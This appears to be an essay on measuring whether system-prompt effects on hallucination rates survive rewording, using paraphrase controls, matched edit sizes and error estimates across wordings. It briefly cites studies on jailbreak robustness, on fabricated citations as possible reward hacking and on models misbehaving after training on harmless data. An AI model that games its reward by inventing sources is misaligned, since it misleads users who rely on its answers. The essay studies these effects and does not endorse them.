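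Finally, a tester can ask a language model whether two prompts mean the same thing. Three models gave the rewordings in that study average similarity scores of 79% to 84%, close to the human ratings. But models can rate similarity too high, as one seems to have done with the rewordings that Liang and colleagues tested. This may be especially likely when a model rates text it wrote itself, so a different model should check the rewordings.

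Researchers also try to prevent changes of meaning when they write the paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) instructs its paraphrasing model to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, presumably because a misplaced "not" can reverse a sentence. That rule would be awkward for the treatment prompt, which contains "not" twice. A writer who has to avoid "do not know" may write "admit ignorance", which doesn't mean quite the same thing.

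### When the check favours the original words

Strictly checking that paraphrases keep the same meaning can make low word overlap harder to achieve. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested how system prompts that describe a personality affect a model's safety. GPT-4o wrote 20 paraphrases of each of five descriptions, and the researchers kept ten per description, all with a BERTScore of at least 0.9.

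BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, then averages the similarities. A word that appears in both texts in a similar context gets a near-perfect match, while a synonym usually gets a lower one. Requiring a minimum score therefore favours paraphrases that keep the original words. The writing instructions further limited variation by calling for close synonyms, the same number and order of sentences, and a length within 10% of the original.

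Passing the threshold is also weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems. Park and colleagues used unadjusted scores, which tend to be high for any two English sentences, and the paraphrases they kept all scored between 0.90 and 0.95. The filter could reject a faithful paraphrase that uses new words and accept a sentence that keeps the same words but reverses the meaning.

With these paraphrases, the five personalities kept the same ranking by how often the model gave unsafe responses, which is some evidence that the meaning of the descriptions mattered. But even this limited rewording raised the average rate for each personality by 6 to 17 percentage points.

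Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, checked meaning more directly. They studied whether models would first help a person or animal at little risk or save an object from immediate damage. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote all 285 of their questions, with instructions to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two choices. Two other models then each made four judgments about every rewritten question:

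- Does it have the same meaning?
- Does it keep the constraints of the task?
- Is it natural English?
- Has the wording changed substantially?

The researchers excluded a question after a single rejection by either model, which left 262 of the 285. They also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes in meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the paraphrases could still have changed meaning.

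In the published example of an accepted paraphrase, an unframed watercolor and a spaniel in a waterproof coat are both out in the rain. The two versions share 36 of their 73 distinct words, an overlap of 0.49. "Watercolor" and "springer spaniel" have no good synonyms, and the instructions required the facts to stay the same. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, rewording changed the share of responses that put the person or animal first by no more than 3 points, and chance could explain each change. This is good evidence that sentence structure didn't cause the models' choices, but weaker evidence about vocabulary, since so many words stayed the same.

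Some texts can be reworded more heavily and still keep their meaning. In *PTEB*, one model's paraphrases had an average edit distance of 0.81 from the originals, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. People who compared paraphrases with originals in eight languages rated their similarity at 4.05 on average, apparently out of 5.

Anonto and colleagues found fewer prompts with similar meanings but little word overlap in their collection of harmless prompts. They divided the prompts into thirds by similarity to the original, by word overlap and by estimated risk. Among those in the highest third for similarity and the lowest for risk, 762 had high overlap and only 171 had low overlap. The 762 may be inflated because the collection includes the original prompts, which match themselves perfectly. The embedding program that measured similarity may also have given higher scores to prompts that shared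 words with the original.

### How the meaning drifts

"Withhold a reply unless fully confident; otherwise admit ignorance" has an overlap of 0 with the treatment prompt, but several differences in meaning could affect the hallucination rate. The treatment tells the model to say it doesn't know, while "withhold a reply" permits silence. A grader that checks for an admission of ignorance might not count an empty response as an abstention.

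The word "fully" may also set a higher standard. Suppose the treatment produces 180 false answers per 1,000 questions, and the paraphrase makes the model abstain on another 100 questions that it would have answered with 85% accuracy. False answers fall to 165, which lowers the hallucination rate from 18% to 16.5%. The paraphrase seems to work slightly better, but it also removes 85 correct answers. A paraphrase that sets a lower standard would make the effect look weaker, as if it depended on the original words.

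"Otherwise" is also ambiguous. After "withhold a reply unless fully confident", it could literally mean "if fully confident", so the model would have to admit ignorance when it is confident. Most readers would dismiss that interpretation, but a small model might follow it.

A paraphrase can also change an instruction's scope. "Answer only if you are certain" applies to the whole answer, while "Leave out anything doubtful" might lead a model to write a biography without the date of birth. Tone can change too. "Admit ignorance" sounds more like a confession than "say you do not know", so it may produce apologies. Low overlap makes such changes more likely because the writer has to avoid the words closest in meaning.

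Wahle and colleagues rewrote the prompts for 120 tasks using 26 types of paraphrase in six families, including changes in vocabulary, syntax and word form. Across five models, changes in vocabulary produced the largest median gain in performance, at 1.26%, followed by changes in syntax at 1.19%. They also searched a large collection of web text for passages resembling each prompt and found no evidence that the successful paraphrases worked because they were closer to such text.

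Some of their examples go beyond rewording. One replaces "should" with "must", which makes an instruction stronger. Another turns a request to determine how people feel about a text into a choice between positive, negative and neutral, which tells the model the possible answers. Either change could improve the results by making the instruction clearer, even if the particular words made no difference.

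### What a paraphrase test can show

If the hallucination rate rises back to baseline under a paraphrase, the effect may depend on the original words, or the paraphrase may have lost part of the meaning. The prompts in Maiti and Chowdhury's *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* show how hard it can be to tell these apart. Small models had to sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories and return the result in JSON. The original prompt had three paraphrases, meant to keep the same requirements.

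Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category under the original and each paraphrase about 94% to 95% of the time. It produced usable JSON in about 98% of cases with the original and the second paraphrase, but in only 31% with the first and third. This may be because the original and the second paraphrase ask for a "list" of three terms, while the other two ask for three terms without using that word. In one published example of a failure, the model wrote the three terms one after another instead of putting them in a list.

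For this model, the paraphrases may have failed because they omitted a requirement. That explanation doesn't work for Llama 3 8B, which did well with the third paraphrase and badly with the second. Maiti and Chowdhury treat the four prompts as equivalent, and a person reading for the general meaning would probably agree.

When several kinds of paraphrase lower a score by similar amounts, lost meaning is a less likely explanation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a measure of honesty based on models' internal activity. It scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Replacing words with synonyms, restructuring the questions, and translating them into another language and back each reduced the score to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model. A few bad paraphrases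 couldn't cause such a uniform drop, so the measure probably depended on the wording of the original questions.

If an effect survives a paraphrase, it doesn't depend entirely on the original words. This doesn't prove that the model understands the instruction, because words with similar meanings often have similar representations inside a model. Anonto and colleagues found that, in Mistral 7B, common words and generic phrases had an average similarity of about 0.75 to 0.95 to their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for rare and specialised words. "Certain" and "confident" may therefore have nearly the same representation, even though they share no tokens.

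A model that learned to abstain after any word associated with caution would pass the test without following the rule about when to answer. An effect that holds across wordings may be enough for someone choosing a prompt for a product. A researcher who wants to show that the model follows the rule also needs prompts that reverse the meaning, as in the earlier table of predictions.

### Writing a fairer paraphrase

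Several independent paraphrases reduce the risk that one bad choice of words will decide the result. A paraphrase doesn't have to avoid every word in the original, as long as the set removes each suspect word at least once. Here are two that divide the work:

> Reply only when sure; otherwise, say that you don't know.

> Unless certain, admit ignorance rather than answer.

The first paraphrase drops "certain" and keeps the instruction to say "you don't know". Its overlap with the treatment is 0.25, or 0.40 if the tester expands "don't" to "do not". The second keeps "certain", drops "you do not know", and has an overlap of 0.13. If both lower the hallucination rate as much as the treatment does, neither phrase is necessary on its own. The effect might still require one of the two, which a third paraphrase without either can test.

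Different authors should write the paraphrases, because one person or model tends to repeat the same substitutions. The tester can give every author the same list of situations, with the correct response to each, without showing them the treatment prompt. The authors then have the same rule to express and are less likely to copy the prompt's words.

People should then rate the paraphrases before anyone sees the hallucination rates. Otherwise, a tester who expects the effect to appear under every paraphrase may look harder for flaws in the ones where it didn't. Li and colleagues rejected their 23 questions without using the tested models' answers, so the results couldn't influence the choice.

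The raters, and the model under test, can also state the rule that each prompt expresses. Specific questions show more than a general rating of similarity. For the treatment and the zero-overlap paraphrase, the answers might be:

| Question | Treatment | "Withhold a reply…" |
|---|---|---|
| What should the model do if it is certain? | Answer | Answer |
| What should it do if it is 95% sure? | Unclear | Probably abstain |
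| What should it write if it is unsure? | That it doesn't know | An admission of ignorance, or nothing |

The last two rows show differences that a similarity score could miss. The tester can remove them by stating a confidence threshold and the exact form of an abstention in both prompts, but this increases their word overlap and changes the treatment.

A model that states the same rule under both prompts may still apply it differently. In eight scenes that Li and colleagues chose because models often put the person or animal first, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on correctly identified the side at greater risk in all 64 conversations, but chose to help the other side in 37 of them. Asking for the rule before the main test can expose a bad paraphrase, but only the model's answers to the test questions can show whether it follows the rule.

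## What happens when reported prompt effects are compared with mere rewording?

Yang and colleagues took 919 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis, and swapped the gender in each one, for example by changing "he" to "she". An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the swap, and on 14.1% when the researchers kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead. Chance could easily produce that difference of about seven questions (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% is not clear evidence of gender bias.

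A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after paraphrasing. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender may have had a small effect of its own, though much smaller than 7.4%.

An irrelevant edit changed about one in seven of the smaller model's diagnoses, so a hospital would have little reason to trust the model, whatever the cause. The comparison with paraphrases only helps to identify that cause, as the reworded baseline does in a hallucination test.

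### Matching the size of the edit

A gender swap may change only one or two tokens, so comparing it with a paraphrase that rewrites half the text would be unfair. Yang and colleagues count the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original text into the edited one, then divide by the number of tokens in the original. They ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point, and allow it up to 50 attempts. In one 58-token patient note, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache".

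To see whether this matching was necessary, they gave Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases of 100 patient cases and varied the share of tokens changed. As that share rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. It stayed flat on a third question, about tests and referrals, because the model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original cases.

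The same cases show how a poorly matched control can create an apparent effect. The researchers compared three edits with two controls, a matched paraphrase and a fixed sentence added to the start of the note ("A family member came with me to the appointment."). The "uncertain" edit added words such as "maybe", and the "colorful" edit added exclamations and words such as "really". For the question about managing at home, the table shows the percentage of answers each edit flipped minus the percentage the control flipped, in percentage points.

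| Edit | Llama 8B, fixed sentence | Llama 8B, paraphrase | Llama 70B, fixed sentence | Llama 70B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Colorful | 26 | 17 | 10 | 2 |

The uncertain edit seems to matter when the control is one short sentence, but not when the control changes a similar amount of text.

Large edits are hard to match with paraphrases. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of the target. One colorful rewrite took 222 token edits to a 58-token note, while the closest acceptable paraphrase took 142. Yang and colleagues preferred paraphrases that fell short of the target to ones that overshot it, so their controls were sometimes too mild. A mild control makes an edit look more influential. This may have inflated the result for colorful rewriting, but it can't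 explain why the other edits showed no effect.

System prompts pose this problem in an acute form, because a treatment often replaces nearly the whole baseline. In the running example, turning the nine-word baseline into the cautious treatment takes 14 word edits, or 156% of the original length. The reworded baseline from the earlier table, "Act as a useful aide. Reply to each query", takes only eight edits, or 89%. A longer version matches the treatment exactly, at 14:

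> Act as a useful aide. Whenever someone sends in a query, reply to that query.

If this prompt leaves the hallucination rate near 30%, the sheer amount of changed text probably doesn't explain the drop to 18%.

### Five effects out of 120

The 100 patient cases come from MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with matched paraphrases. They tested four edits (the fourth removed all mention of gender) on three questions and two Llama models, using five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only five were significant. All five involved the colorful edit on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

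The researchers also checked whether the edits changed answers more than random sampling did. They asked each model every question ten times with the original text and ten times with the edited text. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than sampling alone would produce. In 12 of those 14, the change did not exceed that in the paraphrase comparison. Comparing against repeated runs of the same prompt therefore isn't enough to establish that the prompt's content matters. However, the two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain why some of the 12 effects disappeared.

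With only 100 cases, the tests could easily miss moderate effects. If paraphrasing flips 10% of answers, independently of the edit, an edit would have to flip about 24% to pass the corrected threshold on the flip rate alone. The other measures can detect smaller changes.

### Changes that a flip rate misses

A flip rate counts only changes in the final answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't detect the shift. Two of the other measures, mutual information and the phi coefficient, describe how closely the original answers match the new ones, and they don't detect it either. Both also become useless when nearly every answer is the same, as on the question about tests and referrals.

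The remaining two measures compare the probabilities themselves. If $P(k)$ is the probability of option $k$ with the original text and $Q(k)$ is its probability with the edited text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, are identical, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 to 1, and a shift from 95% to 85% scores about 0.02. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that these two measures were far better than the other three at detecting moderate effects.

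Both measures require the model's probability for each permitted answer. A tester can read these probabilities directly when the answer is a single token such as "yes" or "no". An open-ended answer has no fixed list of options, so the probabilities of its first token are a poor guide to whether the whole answer will be true. Developers of closed models such as Claude also don't provide the necessary probabilities. A hallucination tester could instead ask each question several times under each prompt and use the share of false answers to estimate the probability of a false answer.

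### A bias that survived, and 14 contrasts that did not

Yang and colleagues did find gender bias in a larger experiment. They gave two Qwen3 models biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender and asked for the person's profession. They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "professor" and "nurse". Making the person female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, enough to reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% in an evenly balanced case.

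Most cases were far from evenly balanced between answers, so few answers changed. Across 4,472 biographies, swapping gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more of Qwen3-32B's answers than paraphrasing did. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's flip rate showed no significant gender effect (p = 0.09), but the two divergences and the log-odds did.

DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, gave a different result. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios to compare a white, 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that differed from his in race, gender or age. Describing the person as Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, which would raise a 50% probability of "yes" to 73%. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases on either Llama model. The original DiscrimEval study found discrimination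 in Claude 2.0, a different model, so the new result doesn't contradict it.

These 14 null results are also weaker evidence against bias than they appear, because the tests compared the size of the changes, not their direction. Paraphrases might raise the log-odds in some scenarios and lower them in others, so that the changes average out near zero. Changing race could raise the log-odds by a full unit on average, and the tests would still miss it if the individual changes were no larger than those from paraphrasing. The biography experiment did test direction and found clear bias.

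### Is the paraphrase test too strict?

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a text, the model may have a good reason to change its answer. For example, rewording a patient's note can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The paraphrases then change the model's answers more than wording alone would, and a real effect of gender may go undetected.

Yang and colleagues accept this objection. They reply that the test is conservative, so a null result means only that an effect was indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing, not that there was no effect.

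They also ran two checks on the method. In the first, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, or 84 and 96 percentage points more than with paraphrasing. In the second, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age, which should make no difference. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant difference. The fifth, Kullback–Leibler divergence, had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

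The first check shows only that the test can detect an enormous effect. The test could still miss a moderate effect if the paraphrases had changed the meaning. Such changes are unlikely to explain the gender results, since most of those paraphrases changed very few tokens, and replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" hardly alters a diagnosis. They are a more serious concern for system prompts, where a matched paraphrase may have to replace every word.

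### Framings that outlasted rewording

Some prompt effects are clearly larger than those of rewording. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, had models choose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They changed the presentation in three ways:

- **Values.** They rewrote the scenario to emphasize a value, such as security, that favored the option the model had originally rejected.
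- **Time.** They described the rejected option in terms of the short term and the chosen one in terms of the long term.
- **Vividness.** They described the rejected option in more vivid language.

For comparison, they paraphrased the same part of the text by translating it into another language and back. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the framing first and the paraphrase second.

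| Model | Values | Time | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% / 18.0% | 30.2% / 23.3% | 17.4% / 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 8.6% / 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% / 21.5% | 37.9% / 19.8% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Across a wider group of six model families, the values framing exceeded the paraphrases by an average of 21.3 points, and the time framing exceeded them by 8.6. The vividness framing was no different from paraphrasing. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a reader might have taken Llama's 17.4% as evidence that vivid language sways its decisions.

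The results also differ widely by subject, which the averages don't show. The time framing changed 79% of Llama's decisions in medical emergencies, compared with 42% for paraphrases. In moral dilemmas it changed 12%, compared with 16% for paraphrases.

Hwang and colleagues don't report matching the size of the edits, so part of the 21.3-point gap may be due to the values framing changing more text than the translations did. Some framings also changed more than emphasis. In one example with the highest possible quality score, funding for a community's "immediate needs" became funding for its "enduring needs". Those are different needs, so a model could reasonably change its decision.

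Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, also tested rewording by asking seven models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions, with the same odds expressed either as a gain or as a loss. For example, a user is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup, and is told either that there is a 60% chance of a positive outcome or that there is a 40% chance of not getting one. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. It switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases, and the other changes were all to or from "uncertain".

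The researchers then rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and tested them on three of the models. The recommendation changed between the gain and loss versions in 36.8% of cases with the original templates and in 34.2% with the rewritten ones, a difference that chance could explain. Repeating the same conversational prompt changed the recommendation in only 7.1% of comparisons, so random variation can't account for the framing effect.

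This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the text around the odds. It is much weaker evidence about the wording of the odds themselves, because Zhang and colleagues rewrote only the surrounding scenario and kept the original gain or loss sentence. If the phrase "will not lead to" caused the effect, the rewritten prompts would still have contained it. Testing that would require new sentences for the gain and the loss, such as "six in ten people in this position come out ahead".

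Two prompt changes reduced the framing effect more than rewording did. Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the rate when a prompt is repeated. An instruction to ignore the framing cut it only to 22.8%.

### What carries over to hallucination rates

These studies all concern decisions, advice or classifications, so their numbers don't predict how much a hallucination rate will change. A hallucination test still needs a comparison with rewording, but it also needs a different measure because the rate can rise or fall.

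Suppose the cautious prompt in the running example eliminates 160 false answers and introduces 40 new ones. It moves 200 questions into or out of the "false" category and lowers the hallucination rate by 12 points. Suppose a reworded baseline also moves 200 questions, 100 in each direction, and leaves the rate unchanged. Both prompts change the same number of grades, but only the cautious one reduces hallucinations. The tester should therefore compare the change in the rate under the cautious prompt with the change under the reworded baseline, and use flip rates only to describe how unstable individual answers are.

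In the medical experiments, each case had its own paraphrase, so an odd choice of words affected only one case in 100. An odd choice of words in a system prompt would affect every question, so a single reworded baseline is weak evidence about the effect of rewording in general.

In the gain-loss study, framing mostly changed whether models answered "uncertain", much as rewording SimpleQA questions made some models abstain where they had answered falsely. A small effect is therefore especially suspect if it appears in the hallucination rate over all questions but not in the rate over attempted answers.

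Rewording alone is less likely to account for large prompt effects. Hintsanen's instruction to abstain lowered false answers by 30 to 44 points, while rewording questions changed the average share of false answers by about 9 points at most in the SimpleQA results described earlier. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but rewording would need to have a far larger effect in Hintsanen's test to explain the whole drop. It could more easily explain a five-point effect.

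An effect larger than that of mere rewording may still depend on particular words. For example, the time framing used stock phrases such as "right now" and "in the long run", and the paraphrase comparison can't show whether the model responded to the time scale or to those phrases. Testing this requires a paraphrase of the treatment prompt that shares few words with the original.

### The missing hallucination experiment

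No published study appears to have used a low-overlap paraphrase to test a system prompt's effect on hallucination. The closest is *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a study of invented references that fixed its hypotheses and analysis before querying any models. Its 900 questions covered US court cases, scientific papers and medical research, and some had no correct citation.

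Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The three original base models, which had no post-training, fabricated less when asked. The effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. This difference fell to 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models, one of which was a base model that fabricated more when asked.

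A citation request also tends to produce a longer answer, so Naboulsi included a control prompt that asked for a longer answer but not for citations. The citation request had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the originally planned analysis. This is good evidence that length doesn't fully explain the effect. But each condition used a single line of instruction, so the effect could still depend on its wording. A tester could ask the models to "name the works where a reader could check each claim", which requests sources without using words such as "cite" or "reference".

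Other hallucination studies leave a similar gap. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that relied on things that don't exist, such as made-up software packages. The hallucination rate differed by 21 points between requests framed as documentation and those framed as questions, with an interval from 8 to 34. The framings stayed in the same order after an adjustment for the kind of thing the models had to invent. That adjustment accounts for differences in subject matter, but testing whether the template's exact words mattered would require rewording each framing.

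In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), models fabricated fewer solutions to unsolvable mathematics problems as the prompt gave stronger hints that a problem might have no solution. They rarely abstained on solvable problems. The steady decline in fabrication suggests that the models used the information in the hints, but the study doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of its wording.

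*Tone Matters* (2026) and *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that more forceful prompts generally increased hallucination in models that answer questions about images. In *Tone Matters*, the most coercive prompts sometimes led to refusals instead. Both studies compared prompts at different levels of force but not reworded prompts at the same level, so they can't show how much of the increase comes from wording rather than force.

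Most studies that reword prompts do not also test an instruction whose effect could be compared with that of rewording. Zhong and colleagues compared three versions of a request for authors' names, none of which told the model to be more careful about abstaining. Watson and colleagues reworded users' questions and kept only paraphrases with a similarity score of at least 0.85. That threshold would tend to exclude very different wordings if the score depends on shared words. Ganesh and colleagues call for research on how a paraphrase's distance from the original affects the results. Le Jeune and colleagues came closer to making the comparison by testing several wordings of their request for short answers, but those wordings also differed in role and placement.

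Paraphrase controls are practical. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied models that misbehaved after training on harmless examples. The researchers paraphrased the test questions to reduce their overlap with the training questions, and confirmed the reduction with the Jaccard index and two other measures. Most of the misbehavior remained, but it fell substantially in the Qwen models on questions about gender equality, so shared words probably accounted for part of the effect there.

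A suitable design for system prompts also exists in safety research. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) combined eight kinds of instruction with three levels of clarity and wrote three versions of each combination, for 72 system prompts in all, plus a condition with none. Two versions of its vaguest instruction to answer directly are:

> Be directly helpful and answer the user's request when possible.

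> Focus on giving a useful answer without unnecessary hesitation.

The two prompts share only the word "answer", a Jaccard overlap of 1/18, or 0.06. They differ slightly in meaning, since the first allows for requests the model can't fulfil and the second discourages hesitation. A hallucination study could use the same layout with factual questions if people first checked whether the prompts in each set were meant to produce the same behavior.

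## How many prompts, questions and runs does a sound comparison need?

Repeating the caution experiment with other questions, another wording, a new run or a different grader would give a somewhat different drop each time. The standard error is the typical size of these chance differences. The usual formula for it accounts for the choice of questions and the randomness of a single run, but not for the wording or the grader, so a comparison of one baseline prompt with one treatment prompt can look far more certain than it is.

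### Thousands of questions, one wording

Asking 10,000 questions under the system prompt "Answer only if you are certain" measures the hallucination rate for that wording very precisely. But it gives only one observation of how cautious instructions work, just as measuring one person 10,000 times gives only one observation of human height.

In 1973, Herbert Clark pointed out this problem in psychology. Researchers would test a small set of words on many people and then draw conclusions about language in general, using statistics that treated those words as the only ones of interest. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson later simulated tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both. In extreme cases, these tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

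In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument to most of psychology and offers a rule for classifying factors. A factor is *fixed* if changing it would change the research question, and *random* if another researcher could repeat the study with different examples of it. The prompt's wording is fixed for a company that will deploy that exact prompt, but random for a researcher who makes a claim about caution in general.

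Recent guidance on testing language models applies this reasoning to questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider pool (NIST, *New Report*).

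*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also treats prompt wording and the choice of grader as sources of error. One test used matches that each compared two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but adding more made them narrower without moving them closer to that average.

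### The standard error with and without wording

Suppose the hallucination rate is near 30%, the tester asks 1,000 questions per condition, and the cautious prompt lowers the rate by 6 points. Suppose also that the true rate varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If $p$ is the rate, $N$ the number of answers per condition, $W$ the number of wordings per condition and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between wordings, the standard error of the difference is

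$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\right)}$$

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives $z$, and a result counts as significant at the 5% level when $z$ is above 1.96.

| Design, per condition | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, ignoring wording | 2.05 points | 2.9 |
| 1,000 questions, one wording | 4.7 points | 1.3 |
| 10,000 questions, one wording | 4.3 points | 1.4 |
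| 1,000 questions, eight wordings with 125 each | 2.5 points | 2.4 |

Using ten times as many questions barely reduces the standard error, because the extra questions shrink only the second term in the formula. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over eight wordings nearly halves the standard error without requiring more answers.

Ignoring the wording also produces false positives. Even if caution had no effect on average, a tester who used one wording per condition and the standard error of 2.05 would find a significant difference about 39% of the time. With 10,000 questions, this would happen about 77% of the time.

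The calculation assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the ways to give each instruction, that they vary equally in both conditions, and that each wording gets a random set of questions. It also assumes that the grader makes no mistakes.

The standard deviation of 3 points is also an assumption, and the real figure may be much smaller. When Messing gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU under four prompts, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the one-wording design would have a standard error of 2.5 points and a $z$ of 2.4.

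Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which produced many cut-off responses because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%. Wordings therefore belong in the same condition only if they set the same task and ask for the same form of answer.

A tester with one wording per condition can't estimate $\sigma_w$ at all. Three wordings give a very rough estimate: if their rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 19. With eight wordings the range is about 2 to 6. (Both ranges leave out the noise from having a limited number of questions.)

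The simplest analysis is to calculate one rate for each wording and compare the eight neutral rates with the eight cautious ones in a t-test. Because there are only 16 rates, the ratio must reach about 2.14 instead of 1.96. The 2.4 in the table still exceeds this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.03.

### Asking the same questions under both prompts

The table assumes that each condition uses different questions. Miller recommends asking the same questions in both conditions and analyzing the difference in results on each question, so that an unusually hard set of questions affects both rates alike.

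Suppose 135 of the 1,000 questions stop getting false answers under the cautious prompt and 75 start getting them. The net drop is still 6 points, but the standard error, ignoring wording, falls from 2.05 to

$$\frac{\sqrt{135+75-60^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.4\text{ points}$$

This is close to a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang compared many pairs of models on shared questions and found that the standard error of the difference was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which is also 1.4 points here. Two prompts for one model may agree more often than two models do, which would make the standard error of the difference smaller.

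Pairing removes the variation between questions but not between wordings, so with one wording per condition it lowers the full standard error only from 4.7 to 4.5. With eight wordings per condition, and each batch of 125 questions run under one neutral and one cautious wording, pairing lowers the full standard error from 2.5 to 2.1 and raises $z$ to 2.9.

If the tester instead asks all 1,000 questions under all eight wordings, the 8,000 answers per condition are not independent, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The tester therefore has to treat the answers to each question as a cluster when analyzing the results. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

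### Repeated runs and extra graders

Asking each question several times under the same prompt reduces sampling noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance of the model's score by a third, and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, since this changes the model's behavior and can increase the differences between questions.

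Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over runs can help a lot. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant, but by only 2 to 4 points with averaging. Adding questions, however, reduces both kinds of noise. In Messing's MMLU experiment, using the budget for three runs of each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using it for more questions and then more wordings. Reruns are therefore most useful when no more good questions are available.

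Graders also vary. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when an unchanged grader judged the same responses again, the total moved by about a point but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Regrading averages out this noise, but it doesn't correct a grader's consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate".

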